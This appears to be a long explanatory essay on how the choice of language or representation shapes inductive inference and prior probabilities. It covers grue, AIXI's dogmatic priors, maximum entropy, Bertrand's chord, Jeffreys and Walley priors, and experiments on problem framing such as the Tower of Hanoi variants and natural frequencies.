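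The invariance theorem offers some protection in the long run. Ray Solomonoff's prediction method gives every computable sequence a probability based on the length of its programs. If the true sequence is computable and involves no chance, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of its complexity. For a world of green emeralds, the complexity is 21 bits in V and 20 in U, so the guarantee is almost as good in V. The first green emerald of 2030 also refutes the grue hypothesis. But the guarantee limits the number of mistakes, not when they happen, so it doesn't help someone whose decision depends on the first emerald of 2030. Leike and Hutter add that if the shortest program has more bits than there are observations, the guarantee allows a mistake on every observation.

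Simpler measures that count a model's adjustable numbers have the same problem. Muhlstein compares fitting a line, y = Ax + b, with a parabola of fixed width, y = x² + Ax + b. Both equations have two adjustable numbers, so these measures give them the same score for simplicity, although they make very different predictions.

### An agent that never checks

Mistaken assumptions are harder to correct when a learner also has to act, because its actions affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but theorists have treated it as a standard for ideal behaviour.

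Leike and Hutter show that a badly chosen universal language can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, such as always pulling the left of two levers. The language assigns a very short program to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward if the agent departs from it once. They call the resulting starting probabilities the *dogmatic prior*.

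Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the punishing environment starts with 100 times the weight of all the normal possibilities. Programs written in the ordinary language need only about seven extra bits to run in the language that produces this weighting, so the two languages are close by that measure. As long as AIXI pulls the left lever, the punishing environment produces exactly what the normal ones would, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. The expected value of pulling the right lever is at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, so AIXI will not try it while the left lever has an expected value above 0.01. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that is right one time in three, when random guessing would be right half the time.

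They also construct an *indifference prior*, under which every action is equally good for an agent that counts rewards only over a fixed number of steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior*, which stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action at all. Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence also weights environments by their simplicity in a chosen language, so its scores depend on that language too. With a suitable choice of language, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

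Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural. The languages rule out a general guarantee for AIXI, but they do not show that a language chosen for ordinary reasons would cause such failures. A version of AIXI that maximizes only its next reward does predict sequences well, because the threat of later punishment does not affect it. More exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter note that one agent with a long-run guarantee has to explore by taking actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very harmful or dangerous.

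### Titelbaum's general result

Titelbaum's 2010 paper shows that Carnap's difficulty with the emeralds affects every purely formal theory of evidence. It proves that two assumptions are inconsistent. The first is that evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another when it neither proves nor refutes either. The second is that swapping two predicates throughout the evidence and the hypotheses never changes what the evidence favours. A theory based only on the form of sentences implies the second assumption, so it is incompatible with the first.

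A simple case gives the idea. The evidence is that emerald 1 is green, and the hypotheses are that emerald 2 is green and that emerald 2 is heavy. Most people would say that the evidence favours green. Now treat the two emeralds as a single object, a pair, with four predicates:

- E: the first stone is green
- F: the second stone is green
- G: the second stone is heavy
- J: the first stone is heavy

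This language can express everything the original could. The evidence is now "E", and the hypotheses are "F" and "G". Swapping F and G exchanges the hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged, so a formal theory cannot favour either.

The objection that the new language hides the fact that E and F concern the same colour assumes an answer to what the theory was supposed to settle, which is which properties count as the same from one emerald to the next. A speaker of grue could make a similar complaint about English. In other cases, the hypotheses cover different numbers of possibilities, so swapping predicates cannot exchange them. Titelbaum then splits some possibilities in two by adding an irrelevant fact until the numbers match. The proof covers only languages without "all" and "some", but one clear case of support in such a language is enough for the contradiction.

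The result also matters for informal reasoning. If evidence favours anything beyond what it proves, something other than the evidence must already favour some properties over others. Titelbaum imagines Pedro, who believes the world has a list of special properties and wants to discover it from his evidence. But Pedro cannot tell which list his evidence supports until he knows which properties are special.

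Titelbaum sees three options. People might be able to identify the special properties by reason alone, which he thinks credits human reason with too much. Or there might be facts about what evidence supports that nobody can ever recognise. He objects that supporters of Copernicus could tell that the evidence had come to favour a sun-centred system, although they were wrong about many of the basic categories of astronomy. He prefers a third view, that support also depends on something about the person, such as a language, an upbringing or a set of starting probabilities. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence may reasonably reach different conclusions. He takes the same view of maximum entropy, a method for assigning probabilities. He agrees with its defenders that scientists should use their existing language, but adds that past experiments did not determine which language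 that would be.

Some philosophers think that the way we collect evidence gives us reason to prefer green to grue. The emeralds in our collections would still have been green if nobody had examined them, but they would not have been grue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* distinguishes two versions of the obvious reply, that a speaker of grue could say the reverse, and argues that they fail for different reasons. A related proposal relies on the observation that our evidence that an emerald is grue depends on our evidence that someone examined it before the cut-off date. Christopher Dorst objected that this dependence does not separate green from grue in every language. *Why Doxastic Dependence Defeats Grue* (2019) replies that his argument is inconclusive and that he confuses what our beliefs depend on with what would have happened in other circumstances.

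### Habit, evolution and physics

Goodman's own solution relied on habit. A word is *entrenched* to the extent that people have projected it, and when two projections conflict, we should prefer the one that uses the better entrenched word. People have made many predictions using "green", some right and some wrong, and almost none using "grue". Entrenchment explains people's choices without assuming they have special insight into nature.

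However, an old word can be a bad one. Titelbaum gives the example of a chemist in the late eighteenth century choosing between "oxygen" and "phlogiston", a substance that burning things supposedly released. "Phlogiston" was the established word, but that gave the chemist no reason to think it was the right one. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) argues that entrenchment theory does not solve Goodman's own riddle. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, finds that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to the theory since Goodman proposed it.

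In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, that natural selection shaped it, and that science gradually replaces it with better groupings. Ancestors who grouped poisonous berries with edible ones tended to leave fewer descendants, so the sense we inherited might be a good one. This plausibly explains why people find "green" natural, but it does not by itself justify expecting green emeralds after 2030. Natural selection has only acted on past generations, and until now a creature that projected grue would have done just as well. Quine knew he was using the results of induction to defend induction, and he accepted the circle because he saw philosophy as continuous with science.

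In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that some properties are *perfectly natural*, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world. He looked to basic physics for examples, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This would explain how one vocabulary could be better than another regardless of what anyone thinks, but Pedro would still need a way to find out which properties are natural.

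Pruss (2021) argues that Lewis's list would be the wrong one for everyday reasoning even if we had it, because "green" would be very messy when defined in terms of basic physics. He suggests measuring complexity from the properties that people can observe directly, so that "green" counts as simpler than "grue". This avoids the messiness but relies on the human senses, and Titelbaum gives a reason to be wary of them. "Odourless" may once have seemed a natural category, but the chemicals that people can smell turn out to have almost nothing in common.

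### Convex regions

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposes a geometric test. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, and suggests that natural concepts correspond to *convex* regions, which contain every point between any two of their members. For example, any shade between two shades of green is also green. Grue fails this test. In a space whose dimensions are hue and date of examination, it covers green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and a straight line from one part to the other passes through points that are not grue.

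Convexity also helps to explain how people learn a word from a few examples, since they can infer that the word covers whatever lies between them. But whether a region is convex depends on the dimensions. The ring from the earlier example is not convex in x and y, because the disc is in the middle of it. If the only dimension is distance from the origin, the ring is the interval from 2 to 3, which is convex. Similarly, swapping green and blue on the hue scale for dates after 2030 makes grue convex and green not. The test is useful once we have the right dimensions. For colour, people's judgements of which shades are similar provide independent evidence about the dimensions, but for an unfamiliar subject someone still has to choose them. Igor Douven and Gärdenfors suggested in 2020 that natural concepts are the ones a good engineer would give to creatures with limited memory and perception.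 That makes the choice less arbitrary, but it also makes the answer depend on the creature's needs.

### Facts in place of forms

The philosopher John Norton argues that looking for a general rule was a mistake. According to his *material theory of induction* (2003), whether an inductive inference is good depends on facts about its subject, not on its form. Eagle's *Probability and Inductive Logic* (2023) cites him for the same conclusion. One of his examples compares two inferences of the same form. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can expect all bismuth to do so, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we cannot expect the same of all wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

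The relevant fact about emeralds is that traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal give them their colour, and these traces do not depend on when somebody first looks. Norton's theory fits the way scientists argue about categories, and it explains why no measure of simplicity works everywhere. Norton (2022) similarly argues that virtues such as accuracy and explanatory power depend on how a theory relates to the evidence, not on the theory alone.

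Critics reply that the supporting facts are also general claims learned by induction, since nobody has tested every sample of every element. Norton answers that inductive claims support one another in a network, like the stones of an arch, and that no claim has to come first. Philosophers still disagree about whether this avoids circular reasoning or just makes the circle larger.

A speaker of grue could also translate the chemistry, so that the laws about crystals mention 2030 as well. Norton's response depends on how far the translation goes. If it covers only the colours of emeralds, it will clash with the rest of science, which is a reason to reject it. If it covers all of science, including how instruments and eyes respond to light, the two versions may be the same theory in different notation, with no factual difference between them.

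## Assigning probabilities when the evidence is silent

Carnap's method gave three different probabilities for a second green emerald, depending on the language. The differences came from the probabilities it assigned before anyone looked at a stone. These starting probabilities matter most when there is no evidence, and people often need a number even then. A statistician needs one before any data arrive, and a program may have to act on an object it has no information about.

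The traditional rule for such cases is the *principle of indifference*. In the economist John Maynard Keynes's version, quoted in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015), alternatives are equally probable relative to our knowledge if we know no reason to favour one over another.

*Maximum entropy*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957, extends the rule of indifference to cases where we know something, but not enough to fix the probabilities. *Entropy* measures how evenly probabilities are spread over the possibilities. It equals the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. According to Williamson (2023) in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, we should use the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit the evidence, because it is the least committal about everything the evidence leaves open.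 If we know only that a loaded die shows six half the time, maximum entropy gives 1/2 to six and 1/10 to each of the other numbers. If we know nothing, it gives every possibility the same probability, just as indifference does.

Both rules need a list of possibilities, and that list comes from the representation.

### Colourful objects and flying birds

Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives the example of estimating how probable it is that an unknown object is colourful, treating every possibility as equally likely. If "colourful" is the only word available, there are two possibilities and the probability is 1/2. If the vocabulary instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours, there are eight possibilities, because an object can have or lack each colour. Seven of them include a colour, so the probability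 is 7/8. If an object can have at most one colour, there are four possibilities and the probability is 3/4.

In their other example there is some evidence, namely that half of all birds fly, and the question is whether an unknown thing is a bird. With the basic terms "bird" and "flies", there are four possibilities: birds that fly, birds that don't, other things that fly, and other things that don't. Giving each 1/4 fits the evidence, so maximum entropy makes the probability of a bird 1/2. With the basic terms "bird" and "flying bird", there are three possibilities, because a flying bird has to be a bird. Giving each 1/3 also fits the evidence, but now the probability of a bird is 2/3. The evidence contains nothing about how common birds are. The answer changes only because the second vocabulary cannot separate non-birds that fly from non-birds that don't.

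### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known problem of this kind in 1889. It involves an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If a *chord*, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is picked at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

A chord is longer than the side if it passes closer to the centre than half the radius. There are at least three ways to apply indifference:

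- Treat all distances from the centre as equally likely. Half of them are short enough, so the answer is 1/2.
- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and treat all directions as equally likely. The two sides that meet there divide the 180 degrees of possible directions into three equal parts, and only the middle part gives longer chords, so the answer is 1/3.
- Treat all positions of the chord's midpoint as equally likely. The midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

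Bertrand thought the question was badly posed. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further and proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference. On its account, the principle requires only that rotating the circle should make no difference, and many distributions meet that condition.

The same trouble arises with the colourful object and the unknown bird, which have only a handful of possibilities each, so it doesn't depend on there being infinitely many chords. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes the general point that a finite list of outcomes may not be the right list, because someone could have divided the possibilities differently.

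### What survives every change of description

Critics had long used such examples against maximum entropy. Halpern and Koller asked whether any other method would do better. To answer that, they had to define exactly when two descriptions are equivalent.

They start with a translation from one representation to another, which has to respect "or" and "not". The translation is a *faithful embedding* if one statement follows from another in the old representation exactly when the first's translation follows from the second's in the new one. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" is faithful, and so is converting feet to metres. Translating both "tall" and "rich" as "famous" is not, because it would newly imply that all tall people are rich.

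An inference procedure has *representation independence* if its conclusions stay the same, apart from the translation, under every faithful embedding. Pure logic has this property because it allows only conclusions that must be true. But this limits what we can infer. If we know that at least 90 per cent of birds fly, logic alone doesn't let us conclude anything useful about red birds, because they might be the exceptions.

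Halpern and Koller proved that a representation-independent procedure can do little more than logic when it starts only from facts that are certain. It can conclude that a further claim is certainly true or certainly false if that follows logically from those facts. Otherwise, it can conclude at most that the claim's probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Maximum entropy is therefore not representation-independent, because it can assign a probability of 1/2 to a claim those facts don't settle.

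To sketch the proof, suppose that a procedure with no information gives "colourful" a probability *a* strictly between 0 and 1. There is no information about "red" either, so replacing "colourful" with "red" is faithful, and "red" must also get *a*. The same goes for "blue" and "green". But replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" is faithful too, so that must also get *a*. If an object can have only one colour, the probability of "red, blue or green" is the sum of their three probabilities. So 3*a* = *a*, which is impossible because *a* is more than 0.

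Giving a range instead of an exact probability does not avoid the problem. Suppose the procedure gives "colourful" a probability of at least 1/10. We can replace "colourful" with each of eleven mutually exclusive colours in turn, so each colour must also have a probability of at least 1/10. The total is then more than 1, which is impossible. An upper bound such as "at most 9/10" fails too, because it implies that "not colourful" has a probability of at least 1/10.

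The theorem covers only knowledge that is certain, although in a rich enough language this can include statements about proportions, such as "90 per cent of birds fly". When the starting knowledge is itself about probabilities, there are exceptions. Halpern and Koller describe a procedure that turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise concludes only what follows logically. It is representation-independent but has no practical appeal. In a 1995 version of their paper, they claimed that there were no exceptions under a mild extra condition, but Manfred Jaeger showed that a procedure of this sort was a counterexample.

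Their other main theorem, which covers both kinds of knowledge, shows that no representation-independent procedure can assume by default that unrelated things are independent. That assumption lets a program ignore a bird's colour when predicting whether it flies, so giving it up is a serious loss.

A coin shows why the two are incompatible. Suppose we know only that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and we know nothing about whether it will rain tomorrow. Call it a match if the coin lands heads and it rains, or if it lands tails and it stays dry. If coin and rain are independent, the probability of a match is exactly 1/2, whatever the chance of rain. But we could describe the same situation just as faithfully by replacing "match" with "red", "blue" or "green" and leaving the coin as it was. Each of three mutually exclusive colours would then have a probability of 1/2, which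 is impossible.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon had already asked for something like representation independence in 1961, as a test that would favour one method of inductive reasoning. A commentator pointed out that Salmon's method failed the test. Salmon revised the method in 1963, but Halpern and Koller's results show that the new version cannot be representation-independent in their sense either.

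### Two agents with different sensors

Halpern and Koller take the theorems to support the view that the choice of vocabulary carries information, because it reflects the designer's bias about the world. They compare this with machine learning, where Mitchell had already shown that going beyond the examples requires a bias. (Titelbaum's argument about swapping predicates supports a similar conclusion for theories of evidence.) On Halpern and Koller's view, someone who uses the single word "colourful" treats colourful and colourless things as comparable categories, and 1/2 is a reasonable answer for that person.

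They then raise a difficulty for their own view. Suppose one agent senses temperature and motion and another senses colour and distance, so their vocabularies differ. Neither has observed anything yet, but both can represent the distance to a tree. If vocabulary carries information, the agents may reach different conclusions about that distance. They would then have to change their conclusions if they swapped sensors, even though neither had learned anything about the tree.

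A sensor can be evidence about an area, but only if the choice of sensor depended on facts about that area. If an engineer who knew the area fitted a distance sensor with a range of 10 metres, there are probably trees within 10 metres. A swap made for some other reason would give the agents no such evidence. The example therefore shows that a vocabulary can affect conclusions without carrying information, not that vocabularies never carry any.

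One could also question the definition, because faithful embeddings include strange translations, such as replacing "red" with "sparrow". A reasonable procedure might not have to reach the same conclusions after those. Halpern and Koller agree, but their proof needs only ordinary translations, such as "colourful" to "red, blue or green", and they report that the same argument worked against every other definition they tried. They conclude that the right answer lies somewhere between ignoring the vocabulary and treating it as pure information.

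### Allowing only some changes of description

Halpern and Koller's compromise is to decide in advance which translations between representations are reasonable, then build a procedure whose conclusions stay the same under those translations. The procedure starts with a set of probability distributions instead of just one. As information arrives, it replaces each distribution with the closest one that fits the information, as measured by relative entropy. Halpern and Koller prove that the conclusions stay the same under a faithful translation exactly when the starting sets in the two representations match, so designers need to ensure invariance only when they choose those sets.

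Maximum entropy is the special case that starts with a single distribution in which every possibility is equally likely. Its probabilities stay the same under any translation that splits every possibility into the same number of parts. For example, adding the unrelated word "fragile" to the vocabulary splits "colourful" and "not colourful" into two parts each, and the probability of "colourful" stays at 1/2. Replacing "colourful" with three colours splits only the "colourful" side, so the answer changes. *Measure Selection* (2013) describes maximum entropy as having language independence but not representation independence.

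Halpern and Koller also construct a procedure that assumes by default that separate topics, such as colours and birds, are independent. Its conclusions stay the same under any faithful change of vocabulary within a topic, but not under one that mixes topics. This stability requires it to allow any probability from 0 to 1 for "colourful". Someone also has to decide where one topic ends and the next begins, which is itself a choice of representation.

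### Jaynes and the straws

Jaynes wanted to keep definite answers. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he pointed out that indifference had produced some of the great successes of physics. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases by treating certain arrangements of molecules as equally possible. Experiments confirmed his prediction about how viscosity depends on density, even though it seemed to contradict common sense.

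Jaynes argued that people had applied the principle to events when they should have applied it to problems. Two people who face the same problem with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Changing anything the problem leaves unspecified, such as the size of the circle, must not change the answer. Mathematicians call a family of such changes a *transformation group*.

Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws at Bertrand's circle, with each straw that hits it marking a chord. The problem does not specify a viewing direction, so rotating the circle must make no difference. It does not specify a size either, so the same distribution must work for a smaller circle inside the first. This rules out the method that gives 1/3, which cannot describe the chords of both circles. The probability of a long chord must then be 1/2 raised to some power *q*, which leaves both 1/2 (*q*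 = 1) and 1/4 (*q* = 2) as candidates. Finally, the problem does not specify where the circle is, so the distribution of chords must also be the same for two overlapping circles crossed by the same straws. Only *q* = 1 satisfies this, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely. He explained that any other distribution would have to change if the circle were moved slightly, and that nobody throws straws precisely enough to produce that change.

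Drory showed that Jaynes's answer depended more on the straws than Jaynes realised. Suppose that we throw a dart with a straw that can rotate around it, and wherever the dart lands in the circle, we turn the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves a little, the dart is still the midpoint of a chord, but of a different one. Requiring that the circle's position make no difference now gives *q* = 2, and the answer is 1/4.

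Drory has someone stand at the centre of the circle, spin a pointer, walk to the edge in the direction it shows, spin it again there and draw a chord along the new direction. The circle's size and position don't restrict the angles, which leaves only the way the person faces before each spin. Requiring that this make no difference gives a probability of 1/3.

The same three symmetries support all of Bertrand's answers, depending on how someone produces the chords. Jaynes's experiment confirms a prediction about clumsily thrown straws, but it does not settle what "a random chord" means. Jaynes could not solve another old puzzle this way. A glass contains wine and water, at least half of it wine, and the problem is to find the probability that at least three-quarters is wine. If every fraction of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If every ratio of water to wine from 0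 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/3, because a glass that is at least three-quarters wine has a ratio of at most 1/3. Jaynes suggested that the problem leaves so much open that no answer could satisfy every requirement.

Philosophers and physicists still disagree about Bertrand's chord problem. In 2014 Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi proposed averaging over all the ways of selecting a chord. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel examined their proposal in a 2024 book, and *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) is a reply to him. But in *Are quantum measurements universal?*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) accepts that averaging cannot remove the need for a choice. The principle of indifference always requires a way to compare the sizes of sets of chords, and that has to come from outside the principle, for example from a physical procedure for drawing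 chords.

### Jeffreys priors

Statisticians meet the same problem whenever they choose a *prior*, or set of starting probabilities. Suppose a bag contains an unknown proportion of red marbles. If all proportions are equally likely, the probability that fewer than a quarter of the marbles are red is 1/4, but if all values of the square root of the proportion are equally likely, it is 1/2, since the square root of 1/4 is 1/2.

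In 1946 the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same answer however we write the unknown quantity. The rule measures the gap between two possible values by how easily we could tell them apart from data, and gives equal probability to equal gaps. We can tell 1 per cent from 2 per cent more easily than 50 per cent from 51, so proportions near 0 and 1 get more weight. For the bag of marbles, the probability that fewer than a quarter are red is 1/3, whether we work with the proportion, its square root or anything equivalent.

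The drawback is that the prior depends on the plan for collecting the data. Bernard's (2006) tutorial slides, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, list the versions of the prior for different plans. Suppose an experiment produced eight successes and two failures. If the plan was to stop after ten trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 8.5/11, or 0.773. If the plan was to stop at the second failure, it is 8.5/10.5, or 0.810. The prediction from the same ten results therefore depends on what the experimenter would have done if the results had been different.

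Jeffreys's rule also depends on how the outcomes are divided into categories. Before any draws, it gives red a probability of 1/2 if the categories are "red" and "not red", and 1/4 if they are "red", "green", "blue" and "other". Drawing marbles reduces the difference but does not remove it.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

In a 1996 paper whose central example is the bag of marbles, the statistician Peter Walley proposed the *invariance principle* that inferences from observations should not depend on the categories used to record them. *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability* (De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur, 2007) illustrates the principle with the prediction that the next ball from an urn will be red or green. The prediction should be the same whether the list of categories has separate entries for red and green or a single entry for "red or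 green".

No single sensible prior satisfies this principle, so Walley used a whole set of priors and reported the lowest and highest probabilities they give. His *imprecise Dirichlet model* works as if someone had made a small number *s* of extra draws without recording the colours. The probability of red is lowest if none of the extra marbles was red, and highest if all of them were.

If the first six marbles are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and *s* is 2, the probability that the next marble is red ranges from 1/8 to 3/8. The table compares this range with the results of Jeffreys's rule and the older rule of Bayes and Laplace, which treats every mixture of colours as equally likely at the start.

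| Rule | Red, not red | Red, green, blue, other | Red and nine other colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes and Laplace | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| Jeffreys | 0.214 | 0.188 | 0.136 |
| Walley, *s* = 2 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 |

With no draws, Walley's range runs from 0 to 1, which is about all that Halpern and Koller's theorem allows. The range narrows as data arrive, and *s* is the number of draws needed to halve its width. If *s* is close to 0, a single red marble moves the whole range for red close to 1, and if *s* is very large, the range hardly narrows. Bernard suggests an *s* of 1 or 2.

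Wilfred Perks proposed a rule in 1947 that gives a single probability for red, but that probability changes with the list of categories. Bernard shows that across every possible way of dividing up the colours, including dividing red into shades, Perks's rule gives answers from 1/7 to 2/7 for these six draws, which is exactly Walley's range when *s* is 1. Jeffreys's rule can give anything from 0 to 1 when the categories vary in the same way, however many marbles we have drawn.

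Walley's approach gives a range of probabilities instead of a definite answer. A range of 1/8 to 3/8 does not settle whether to accept a bet that the next marble will be red, at a price that would be fair if the probability were 1/4. The invariance is also limited to merging and splitting categories. The model assumes that the order of the draws does not matter, but what this assumption implies depends on the vocabulary used to record them, so Goodman's puzzle applies to Walley's model as well. Suppose that "gred" means red for the first six marbles and blue for later ones. Someone who records the draws as "gred" and makes the same assumption about order will treat red marbles among the first six as evidence that later ones will be blue.

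A more practical weakness appears when observations can be wrong. If there is even a small chance of recording a blue marble as red, the range for red stays at 0 to 1 however many marbles we draw. This happens because the set of priors includes some that are almost certain the bag has no red marbles. If observations were always correct, drawing one red marble would refute these priors, but if any observation might be a mistake, every red marble can be attributed to error under them.

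Later work has found other methods that satisfy Walley's principle. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) presents one based on a different theory of evidence, which also gives ranges instead of single probabilities. De Cooman and colleagues strengthened the principle for cases of complete initial ignorance and asked whether Walley's model was the only reasonable one that satisfied it. In 2015 de Cooman, Jasper De Bock and Márcio Diniz showed that infinitely many models satisfy both the stronger principle and a condition on how to predict when we learn that the next observation belongs to a particular group of categories, so someone who accepts both still has to choose a model.

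## Choosing the form in which a person or a language model gets the problem

A problem can take several forms that contain the same information. An ideal reasoner would treat these forms alike, but people and language models often don't. This makes people and language models useful for studying representation, because a researcher can keep the problem and the solver fixed and change only the form.

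### Monsters and globes

The *Tower of Hanoi* is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the 1970s the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the three-disk puzzle as stories about monsters. In "Monster Move", three monsters pass globes to one another. In "Monster Change", each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. Using the rules that Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, print for the two stories, we can match each part to the original puzzle:

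| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Three pegs | Three monsters | Three globe sizes |
| Three disks | Three globes | Three monsters |
| A smaller disk | A larger globe | A larger monster |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | A monster with two globes can pass only the larger one | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's globe can change |
| No disk can go on a smaller one | No globe can go to a monster with a larger one | No globe can change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

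Every version has the same 27 arrangements and the same legal moves between them, but people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared more versions in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985). The hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

They explained the difference by how much people had to keep in mind. In Monster Move, people can quickly compare two globes held by the same monster, but they take longer to compare globes held by two monsters. In Monster Change, they first have to imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with another. But the extra time per move was far too short to explain a ratio of 16 to 1. Most of the difference came from a long opening phase of slow moves that left people no nearer the goal. They then finished in a quick burst that looked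 almost the same in every version. Kotovsky and Kushmerick argue that remembering the rules at first took up so much memory that people couldn't plan even two moves ahead. Once they had learned the rules through practice, they could plan, and soon finished.

The form of the puzzle affected which method people could use, much as the notation for prices limits how a cash register can add them. The equipment matters too. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who solved Monster Change by moving objects on a screen took half as long as people who used paper and pencil.

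### Dominoes on a damaged board

In the monster puzzles, people have all the concepts they need from the start. The *mutilated checkerboard* is hard in another way, because the easy solution uses a concept that the question need not mention. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off an 8-by-8 board, and the question is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can exactly cover the remaining 62 squares.

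Most people start by trying to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, and every layout fails. We can prove that no layout works by numbering the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and colouring a square black if its row and column numbers have an even sum and white if the sum is odd. The sums of neighbouring squares differ by one, so every domino covers one black and one white square, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. The missing corners, at row 1, column 1 and row 8, column 8, have sums of 2 and 16, so both are black. That leaves 30 black squares and 32 white ones, which the dominoes cannot cover.

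Craig Kaplan and Simon (1990) gave people the mutilated checkerboard problem on one of four boards: a blank one, one with coloured squares, one with "black" and "pink" printed on alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter" printed instead. People with the bread-and-butter board solved it about twice as fast as people with the blank board and needed fewer hints. The other two groups fell in between. The words "bread" and "butter" may have helped more than colours because people expect a checkerboard to have colours and may not think about them, whereas the unexpected words make them wonder why they are there.

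Kaplan and Simon explained the solution as the result of an ordinary search for a better way to describe the board. One useful rule of thumb was to notice what stays the same across failed attempts, such as the fact that the two squares left over after placing 30 dominoes always have the same colour. *What makes an insight problem?* treats their explanation as an exception, because other theories of this kind had made little progress in explaining sudden insight.

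People could work out what the words add from the blank board, but whoever printed them had already solved part of the problem. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, calls a solution creative if it uses concepts absent from the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it, and gives the checkerboard as his example. By that definition, the same proof is less creative when the board already has colours. The dispute over BACON raised the same issue, since a column of true orbital periods already contained part of the astronomy.

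### Percentages and counts

Suppose that 1 per cent of the women who attend routine breast screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and for 9.6 per cent of women without it. How likely is it that a woman with a positive test has cancer? *Bayes' theorem*, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, divides the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

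(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 = 0.078

In a group of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8 per cent.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage called counts of this kind *natural frequencies*. In their 1995 experiments, students reasoned correctly on 16 per cent of such problems when they got probabilities and on 46 per cent when they got counts. Later experiments found lower rates for both. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, cited in Weber, Binder and Krauss's *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (2018), found averages of 4 per cent with probabilities and 24 per cent with counts.

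Weber and colleagues found that many of those people had turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck on the formula. People don't always work on a problem in the form they receive it, and an experiment controls only the form they receive.

The effect also depends on who is solving the problem. According to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, inexperienced business students gained more from counts than experienced managers did. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes an experiment in which 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists solved the screening problem correctly from probabilities, and 87 per cent did after learning to translate probabilities into counts. The improvement was much bigger than in the meta-analysis, but the training changed the solvers as well as the form of the problem, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

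People may not notice when the form of a problem misleads them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost 30 per cent of the people given counts correctly worked out what a positive result meant, while almost nobody given percentages did. Yet the two groups rated the information about equally useful.

Brase and Hill (2015) explain in their review, *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, that psychologists agree on how to write questions people can answer but disagree about why those questions work. Some think people reason well about counts because, for most of human history, they learned how common things were by meeting them one at a time. Others think counts help because they show which groups contain which others, so it is clear that the 8 women are among the 103. On this view a good diagram should help too, and *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*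 reports that tree diagrams and tables do, especially when they contain counts.

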